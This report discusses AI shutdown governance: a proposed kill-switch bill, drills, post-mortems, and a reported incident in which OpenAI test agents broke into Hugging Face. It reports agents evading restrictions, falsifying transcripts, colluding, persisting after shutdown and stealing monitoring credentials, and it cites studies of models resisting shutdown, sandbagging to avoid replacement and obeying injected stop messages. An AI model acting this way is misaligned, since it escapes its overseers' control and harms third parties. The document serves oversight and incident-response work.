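US lawmakers have proposed making shutdown a legal requirement for the largest developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company offering such a system to others would be covered if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

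Companies above these thresholds would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off all users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down completely

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) states that developers would need the ability to throttle (slow down) their systems too, but the bill only tells the department to consider requiring graduated measures, including throttling and a switch to a backup system.

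A covered incident is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a "loss-of-control scenario". If the department decides such an incident has occurred, it can order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. It must consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence first. The company must then preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify this.

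A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department considered the request. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the higher daily penalty would be about 4% of its annual revenue from the system.

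Supporters argue that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, adds that a reliable way to stop a model lets its developer move faster. The strongest objection is that the bill gives the department too much discretion. It defines loss of control as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which, read literally, could cover a fairly ordinary fault. The department would decide what qualifies, and a company would have to obey before any court reviewed the decision. The bill does offer some protection by requiring orders to be proportionate.

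Emergency orders would also be too slow for many agent failures. Officials first have to learn of the incident and consult two other agencies, and an agent may do most of its damage before they finish. The bill's requirement that a company have a working shutdown is probably more useful, because the company can use it without waiting for an order.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted

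Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the intrusion, but the bill's text makes that doubtful. All four kinds of covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test of hacking ability. Red-teaming means attacking a system, or prompting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

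The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". The government could argue that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled once agents reached the internet, and that another company's servers were never part of the test. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without requiring it to be controlled. The agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they attacked.

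If the exclusion didn't apply, the intrusion would probably qualify, because the agents pursued their tasks in ways OpenAI hadn't intended and evaded its restrictions, and some falsified parts of their transcripts. But the bill may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had never released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to others. The definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing, so an expensive unreleased model might be covered if its developer also sells a qualifying one. However, the duties in the bill refer to the technology the company offers, which favours the narrower reading.

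On balance, OpenAI's argument that the intrusion didn't count would have been the stronger one. The gap may be due to timing, since the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack. Congress could close the gap by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment, and by stating that unreleased models count.

Lieu's office also says the bill addresses a case in which the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. But the bill's text doesn't cover that case either, because an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred, not just a dangerous ability.

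### Where the bill stands

According to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill had 12 cosponsors by late October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and the House had held no recorded vote on it. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position to do so, because House Democrats, who will soon take control of the chamber, elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

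The company with the payments agent wouldn't have to comply with the Act, because it doesn't sell a model. But it could lose the model its agent runs on if the government ordered the developer to shut that model down. The Anthropic case shows that this can happen under existing law. The company's plan for moving payments to clerks or a simpler program should therefore work even if the model becomes unavailable without warning.

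## Testing whether the shutdown works

The payments company has a five-step procedure for stopping its agent, but nobody will know whether it works until staff have tried it. Bain writes that an untested stop is "at best" a hope. The manager on duty may not have access to the payment gateway's controls, or a software update may have opened a second route to the bank. The company would notice a fault in the agent's everyday payment software within days because it uses that software constantly, but a broken stop mechanism can go unnoticed for a year because nobody needs it.

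### Three kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a discussion exercise, which takes an afternoon. The people who would handle an emergency meet, and someone reads out an invented one. For example, it is three on a Sunday morning, the agent has paid four invoices from a supplier nobody recognises, and the manager on duty isn't answering. Each person says what they would do and whom they would call. The exercise might reveal that two managers each think the other can close the gateway, or that the bank's emergency number only works in office hours. It can't show that the gateway would close, because nobody touches the system.

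To find out whether the shutdown works, the company needs a live drill on a copy of the system, with fictitious suppliers and a mock bank. Testers run several instances of the agent at full speed and have them hand work to the warehouse agent and queue payments for later. Staff then carry out the shutdown. Because no money is at risk, testers can try the worst cases, such as replacing the agent with a simple program that ignores every instruction to stop and keeps requesting payments.

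A shutdown drill run on a copy of the system can miss faults, because the copy may differ from the live system. Knight Capital's technician failed to update one of eight servers, and a drill on a correctly updated copy would not have revealed the mistake. Staff also know that a drill is under way, so the company learns little about how quickly they would notice a failure on an ordinary day.

An unannounced drill in production can measure that. Testers might register a supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, send the agent forged invoices in its name, and set the gateway to pay that supplier no more than $1,000 in total. Only a few people know about the drill, and one of them is ready to call it off. At worst, the company pays itself $1,000 and suspends genuine payments for an hour, which costs about $5,000 on the earlier figures. The drill can't show how staff would cope with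 losing $600,000 a minute. If the company holds drills too often, staff may mistake a real failure for a drill, so they need a rule to treat every alert as real until someone in charge says otherwise.

### What to measure

The company should decide what counts as a pass before each drill, or it will be tempted to count a slow, messy stop as a success. In one drill, it might run the payments agent at full speed on a copy of the system. It could then make changes and repeat the drill.

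| Measure | First drill | Later drill | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | From the first bad payment until a person knows of it |
| Time to decide | 15 minutes | 1 minute | Until someone orders a stop |
| Time to stop | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Until the last payment leaves the gateway |
| Payments made after the order | 150 | 60 | The gateway's log, compared with the bank's records |
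| Copies left running | 1 | 0 | A search of every machine, repeated some days later |
| Time to restore service | 9 hours | 4 hours | Until urgent invoices are being paid again |

The total time to stop the agent falls from 30 minutes to 6, mostly because the manager on duty no longer has to ask anyone before ordering a stop. Without a cap, this reduces the exposure from $18 million to $3.6 million. With the cap working, the company would lose at most $1 million in either case. The faster stop matters if the cap fails, as Knight's limit did.

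The board should see the slowest shutdown time as well as the typical one. If five drills take 6 minutes and a sixth takes 20, the uncapped exposure could be $12 million.

Staff should look for leftover copies, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, and for ways to regain access, which OpenAI's agents had also left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. One of the accounts made on 19 July still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping the test runs.

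After a shutdown, clerks or a simpler program should quickly take over urgent payments. The company shouldn't set a target for how soon the agent itself returns, because that would encourage managers to skip diagnosing what went wrong.

### How little a run of successes proves

Suppose the stop has the same chance *p* of failing in every drill, and the drills are independent. The chance that *n* drills in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

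(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 drills without a failure, a board can be 95% confident only that the stop fails no more than about 10% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 drills can't establish that. This table uses the exact formula because the shortcut 3/*n* overstates the upper limit when there are few drills.

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate that is still plausible | Time needed at one drill a month |
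|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 10% | 2½ years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |

Even these figures are generous. Thirty drills in one week with the same staff are not independent, because all of them could miss the same weakness. If the company spreads the drills over two and a half years, it will probably change the model, the gateway and the people on duty during that time, so the early drills will reveal less about the current system.

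The company can get much more evidence about the software than about the people. Every night, a program could start the agent on the copy, close the gateway and check that the mock bank receives nothing more. After 300 clean nights, a failure rate of about 1% would still be plausible for that part of the stop. The company can't test the manager on duty that often, so the human part will remain much less certain. Management should report the results for the software and the people separately.

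A second way to stop payments, such as a call to the bank to freeze the account, can help more than another 30 drills. If each method fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. The failures aren't independent if the same manager has to operate both methods, because neither works when that manager doesn't answer the phone.

### Why real emergencies go worse than drills

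In a drill, staff usually know that they should stop the agent. In an emergency they first have to accept that something is wrong, and there is often an innocent explanation, as there seemed to be at OpenAI on 27 June. They also have more to lose, because a mistaken stop in production delays payments to suppliers and may embarrass whoever ordered it, while a mistaken stop on a copy does no harm.

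An emergency can also damage the tools that staff need, such as the monitoring tool whose credentials OpenAI's agents took. Drills rarely include an attack on the alarm system.

The company can make its drills more realistic by holding them at night, leaving out the person who usually takes charge, or switching off a monitoring screen halfway through. Even then, the board should assume that a real stop would take longer. If it took twice as long as the six-minute drill, the uncapped exposure would be $7.2 million.

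### Replaying a past incident

Another way to test a monitor is to run it on the records of an old failure and see when it would have raised an alarm. OpenAI did this and says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have come in time.

The claim is less impressive if the monitor in the replay had been improved with hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour in this incident. No monitor could have had those improvements in July. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, didn't check the claim either, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of their study.

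The replay is still useful, because a monitor that missed the incident even with hindsight would be inadequate. Anthropic found such a gap when it checked its new monitors against its own incidents. But OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

A replay tests the monitor more fairly if it uses failures the monitor's builders have never seen. A company with few real failures could have one team create forged invoices while another builds the monitor. The company should also run the monitor on records from ordinary days, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every failure in the replay.

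### Whether agents interfere with a shutdown

Most drills assume that the agent won't resist. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 15 models in 6,944 simulated conversations. In each one, a simulated person left the agent to handle a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, restriction or replacement. In 26% of the conversations, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

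In 70% of the cases of resistance, the needed outcome never happened. In 35% of those cases the agent promised to take the necessary step and didn't, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't.

These rates don't predict what a company's own agents will do. The researchers designed most of the scenarios to encourage resistance, and they counted handing the decision back to the person as delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases, and many companies would prefer an agent that does so.

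Models resisted plain orders to stop much less often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate in the other experiment, never exceeded 1.1% here. A model's resistance rate therefore depends heavily on the test, so a single figure from a supplier is not enough to judge the model.

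When Biyani and colleagues removed the models' way to check requests, most models complied less often. Claude Fable 5's failures rose from none to 23% on one set of tasks. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32, but Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. If an agent obeys any message telling it to stop, an attacker could easily halt a company's payments.

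Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AI judges rated most of the tests built from standard software tasks as very likely to be evaluations, but rated tests built from real developers' conversations as about as natural as ordinary use.

### Self-preservation, the task or unclear instructions

Researchers disagree about why models resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned partway through a list of maths problems that they would be shut down. Three of the 13 models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

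Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear, and weaker still about catastrophes, since nothing serious was at stake. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, accepts that such experiments show that resistance is possible but not how common it is. But it argues that an instruction is only one more consideration for a model to weigh. In Schlatter's experiment, models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system instructions, which should carry more weight.

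Unclear instructions can't explain every case. In the tests built from developers' conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish their work first. One model, told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

There is also some evidence that agents try to preserve themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that agents deliberately did badly on a test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. When the researchers told a coding agent to delete itself, it resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose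 AI* (2026) found that earlier studies couldn't separate self-preservation from the effects of how researchers had designed the scenarios.

The best-supported explanation for resistance to ordinary stop requests seems to be that agents are trying to finish a task, and unclear instructions make the resistance worse. The newer results suggest that consequences for the agent itself also affect some models, although nobody can establish a motive from behaviour alone. The cause matters when a company wants to reduce resistance. Clear priorities and a working fallback might help if the agent is intent on its task. When the agent was threatened with restriction instead of deletion, the share of conversations in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%.

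### A switch that works without the agent

Whatever the cause, the company shouldn't need the agent's help to stop it. When agents in Zhang's experiment resisted, they blocked the necessary step 82% of the time if they had to carry it out themselves, but less than half the time if it would happen automatically unless they interfered.

The payment gateway is a stronger safeguard because the agent has no control over it. Biyani and colleagues point out that, in their own tests, an agent's reply of "stopped" doesn't prove that the program has ended. The payments agent's shutdown should pass a drill only if the gateway's log and the bank's records show that payments stopped, even when testers have replaced the agent with a program that ignores the order to stop.

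## Investigating after a failure

Suppose the payments agent sends 50 payments of $20,000 to a fake supplier early one Sunday, until the $1 million cap blocks further payments and staff shut the agent down. The company needs a post-mortem, an investigation that establishes what happened, why, and what must change. Suppliers expect their money on Monday, so managers will be tempted to repair the first fault they find and restart the agent, much as OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

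### The order of work

| Step | What the company does | When the step is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Copies the logs, settings and queue, and secures the exact model version, before anyone rebuilds a system | Someone outside the payments team holds a copy and has checked that it opens |
| 2. Fix the scope | Lists the questions, the dates and the systems to search | The audit committee has approved the list |
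| 3. Rebuild the timeline | Combines the agent's actions, the bank's records and people's decisions | Every payment and decision is on it, or marked unknown |
| 4. Test the causes | Reruns the agent on a copy, changing one thing at a time | Each proposed cause has survived an attempt to disprove it |
| 5. Notify those affected | Tells the bank, any real supplier whose name the thief used, and the authorities | Each has confirmed receipt |
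| 6. Assign the changes | Gives each change to one person, with a date | The committee has the list |
| 7. Check the changes | Has internal audit repeat the attack later | It fails |

Notification comes fifth because the company needs some facts first, but the company shouldn't wait until it has settled on an explanation. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens while it was still working out whether the intruders had reached customer data. On a Friday, Anthropic identified three break-ins by its models, and it told the affected organisations the following Monday. That is fairly quick, but a company whose passwords have been stolen would want to know the same day.

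Files that OpenAI had saved contained Hugging Face credentials, which helped it connect its own investigation with Hugging Face's. But saved evidence is of little use if nobody reads it. OpenAI's rebuild of its package service in early July wiped the agents' message board from the live system, but OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage. Someone who searched that copy before the restart would presumably have found the messages.

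The investigation should cover events well before the alarm. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package service, three months before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The timeline also has to include what people did. OpenAI's table of key events skips from 26 to 29 June, omitting the alert of 27 June and the advice that the run didn't need to stop, although both appear in the report's text.

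Investigators may also struggle to put events in order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against agents, mentions inconsistent clocks as one difficulty. For the payments agent, the bank's confirmation times can help align the other records.

To test a cause, the company can run the agent repeatedly on the same evidence. Suppose it gives a copy of the agent the forged invoice, which contains a hidden note, 40 times, and the agent requests the payment 31 times. When the company removes the note and repeats the test, the agent requests the payment once. The note was therefore the main trigger. The company then puts the note back and makes the gateway hold every payment to a new bank account until a person has phoned the supplier. The agent still requests the payment about 31 times because the model is as easy to fool as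 before, but no money leaves.

This kind of test also helps the company choose a strong enough fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that if the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. A model that was deliberately subverting its instructions would get around the filter, so the company would need more expensive protection.

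Each entry in a list of changes should include a specific action, a date and a responsible person, as in "From 1 March, the gateway holds payments to new accounts; the finance director is responsible." "Improve monitoring" is a poor entry because nobody can tell when it is done. In its August plan, OpenAI describes several changes as still in development and gives no completion dates. Its board needs a version with dates. Internal audit should test each change soon after it is made and again some months later. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a new security gap within weeks.

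### Who should lead

The head of security or internal audit can lead most investigations, as long as that person doesn't run the agent. This fails when senior managers' decisions may have caused the harm, because the investigator would have to judge people who control the investigator's budget and career.

OpenAI faced this problem in July. Executives had reportedly dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring and made many day-to-day security decisions themselves. OpenAI said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, but the response teams reported to executive leadership. A committee that oversees management's review has much less control than one that hires its own investigator.

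In a case like this, independent directors should appoint an outside investigator who has no other business with the company, and give that person a separate lawyer. The investigator should report to those directors. Managers can correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed from the public version, but they shouldn't decide the findings or see them first. Directors who received earlier warnings are witnesses too. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had taken security concerns to the board, so any director who heard them should not help choose the investigator.

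The board doesn't have to commission the whole investigation. Management's engineers know the systems best and can rebuild the technical timeline, with an outside firm checking the important findings. The board should commission separate answers to these questions:

- What did managers know before each important decision, and why did they decide as they did?
- Which warnings should have reached directors, and where did they stop?
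- Is it safe to restart?
- Do the promised changes work six months later?

Internal audit could lead the investigation of the $1 million fraud. If the finance director had earlier refused to pay for phone checks on new accounts, the audit committee should take over.

### Four kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three kinds, including system and contextual factors. System factors are choices that stay the same wherever the agent works, such as its training data and feedback, training methods, system instructions and the program around the model. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a webpage containing false information.

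The third kind is the agent's own errors, which Ezell and colleagues call cognitive. An agent can overlook an input, misunderstand what it means, choose a bad action or carry out a good one badly. The term refers to observable mistakes and doesn't imply the agent thinks like a person.

For the forged invoice, the hidden note is a contextual factor. The surrounding program passes text from invoices to the model without checking it, which is a system factor. The agent made an error of understanding when it treated a stranger's note as an instruction from the company. This error led most directly to the loss, but Ezell and colleagues regard such errors as arising from the other two kinds of factor. A company that only trains the model to recognise this particular note has therefore left most of the problem in place.

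However, none of their three categories covers how a company set its deadlines, staffed its night shift or handled a warning. They cite a method from aviation that also examines supervision and the organisation, and they describe causes as ranging from organisational practices to individual error, but a company could follow their scheme carefully and never ask why a manager ignored an alert. The company should add organisational causes as a fourth category and look for them in emails, minutes, on-call rules and interviews, because the agent's log won't contain them.

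Here are all four applied to 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test didn't need to stop.

| Kind of cause | What contributed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI trained the research model for persistence, and training sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in unintended ways | Compare versions of the model saved earlier in training |
| Context | Some tasks may have been impossible, and agents could reach a shared package service | Rerun the agents with solvable tasks, or without the service |
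| Agents' errors | Agents treated a company system as fair game, although it wasn't their target | Read their reasoning, then rerun them with clearer limits |
| Organisation | Staff traced the alert to the test and saw no need to stop it; nobody had halted the work after a team's sighting in May | Interview those involved, and read their messages and the on-call rules |

The system, the context and the agents' errors explain why there was an alert, but only organisational causes can explain why the test continued after people had investigated the alert. OpenAI has published very little about the decision to continue, although it has published a great deal about the model and its tasks.

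Investigators should also ask whether a different decision would have changed the result. Agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, but the first confirmed use of the plug-ins that gave them lasting control of the package service was on 29 June. Stopping the agents on 27 June and then searching properly could therefore have limited the damage to that service. It would probably have protected Hugging Face only if managers had learned from the search how much the agents were cooperating, because the agents escaped in July through other flaws.

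### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). While fighting the intrusion, the company's staff had retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and they matched these with the company's own records. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and an AI model deciphered most of them.

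Hugging Face had more trouble than it expected finding a model to help with its investigation. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly published model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. A smaller company could ask its outside forensic firm whether the firm already has one.

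Hugging Face could establish from these records what the intruding agents had done to its systems. It found the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests. It had less evidence about their motive, because it had their commands but not their full reasoning. It believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but METR, which could read the reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

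### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had the transcripts, the training records and the staff to investigate almost anything, but at first it published little. Three days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

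That report is strongest in explaining why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. It also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the research model's training runs.

It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, although those made up only 22% of the test. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed, but it doesn't show exactly how, since agents on hard tasks also worked for longer and so had more time to discover the board.

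Outsiders could not do this work on training without OpenAI's data, and OpenAI decided what to publish. The company said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The security advisers it quotes say OpenAI's report does not answer broader questions about standards and controls.

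### What METR and Redwood Research could see

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. They interviewed nine researchers and had about 1,300 transcripts by the end, including the agents' full reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

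The extra visits corrected mistakes. The first set had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, but it was usually the name of one agent that was directing hundreds of others. To check that the final set was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

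The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR warns that Sol made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. But six days wouldn't have been nearly enough to read the transcripts without AI.

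The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full investigation needs, and this investigation fell well short of that standard.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No use of the research model, which ran about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
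| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The investigators couldn't use the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible emergency measure, but it meant nobody could test how far the model would have gone under other conditions. A developer should plan how investigators can run a quarantined model safely on isolated machines.

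OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested about whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. METR says the published report points out every redaction that matters to its conclusions.

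The investigators praised the access and called it an excellent precedent. Some online critics replied that a report the company could redact shouldn't be called independent. METR gives the critics some support, since it knew the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings.

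The evidence suggests that the investigators did their analysis independently but relied on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Their findings about what the agents did deserve considerable trust, partly because some corrected OpenAI's first account. The findings are not evidence that OpenAI was well managed, because nobody asked the investigators to examine its management. A board can reduce the reliance on goodwill by agreeing on access, scope and publication rights before a failure occurs.

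### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic published its first account of its models' break-ins on 30 July, a week after it began investigating. In September, after experiments, it largely withdrew its first diagnosis, which was that the cause was an operational failure. Nobody had done such experiments on OpenAI's research model.

Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when they added clues that it was unauthorised. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its environment was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions about permitted targets might therefore have made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead, but Mythos 5 seems to need a change in training.

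The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, leaving out the events that led up to each result. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The original model had therefore seen understandable evidence that the system was real and explained it away.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in training. It hadn't studied its fourth incident in the same depth, and it was judging its own product. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check the analysis. It also signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. As written, this is much broader than METR's access at OpenAI. The agreement had already helped, because Anthropic discovered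 the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

The July report was still worth publishing, because a quick account lets other companies check their own systems. But its claims about what the models believed were too confident. A first report should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect, and give a date for the next version.

Some repairs can also begin before the diagnosis is complete. Cutting a test off from the internet, for example, is worthwhile whether the model was confused or reckless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made while the analysis was still going on.

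### Reporting deadlines

A company may have to report a failure long before it understands the cause. The main reporting rules for AI are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act, and the EU code of practice that developers can sign. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when a failure exposes personal data.

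| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | Not excluded |
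| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Unclear, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Generally not covered |
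| GDPR | Any organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Covered |

These periods are from the rules as adopted, but lawmakers keep revising AI laws, so the company's lawyers should confirm them at least once a year. Article 73 may have little effect for now. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it has applied since August 2026, while the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

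A rule can cover internal models and still miss a serious incident. California's definition of a reportable incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and the agents aimed their deception at an automated scorer, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, although the research model, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, was never on the market.

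The company with the payments agent isn't a developer, so most of these rules don't apply to it. But if the agent sent suppliers' personal details to a thief, the company could have 72 hours to tell a European data-protection authority. It should record when staff first learned of the failure, because the 72 hours may run from then.

### Legal privilege and publication

In the United States, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. A related rule protects much of what lawyers and their experts prepare for expected litigation. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the investigators. OpenAI says its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were hired to assist counsel.

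Legal privilege helps managers get frank advice about whether the company broke the law, which they won't get if every draft can be read out in court. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a court may refuse to protect a report that the company would have needed anyway to repair its systems. If lawyers control every document, engineers and directors may not get the findings they need.

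Publication helped other companies in this case. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and four days later OpenAI could compare it with its own evidence. But a report can also expose private data or reveal a flaw to attackers, and Pustozerova and colleagues add that attackers might target the reporting systems themselves. These risks justify delaying some details until a repair is ready, but not withholding the whole account.

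The company should write a factual report covering the timeline, the causes and the changes, and should expect outsiders to read it. Legal advice on liability should go in a separate, confidential document. Directors should receive both. If lawyers want to remove a finding from the factual report, they should have to explain to the committee what harm publishing it would do.

### Blame and candour

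Anthropic wrote in its July report that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture". It handled the repairs as if it were solely responsible, although a partner had built the misconfigured tests. The argument for a blameless approach is that people who expect punishment hide mistakes that investigators need to hear about.

Some outsiders want more accountability. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment from 1988 that spread out of control across the early internet. A prosecution would be difficult because the law is aimed at deliberate intrusion, and the threat of one would give engineers a reason to say nothing without a lawyer. But a blameless investigation should still cover people's decisions. An investigator can write "the on-call responder" instead of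 a name and still explain what that person knew and why continuing seemed reasonable.

The board should promise in advance not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly. The promise shouldn't cover people who destroy evidence, lie to investigators, retaliate against a colleague who raised a warning, or knowingly break a shutdown rule. Someone other than the person leading the post-mortem should handle those cases, so that witnesses don't see every interview as a disciplinary hearing.

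Senior managers set the rules and had time to think, so they deserve less protection than the staff on duty. The staff who responded on 27 June had to judge an unfamiliar alert, perhaps without clear instructions. The executives who reportedly turned down better monitoring had months to reconsider. An investigator should ask them for their reasons first.

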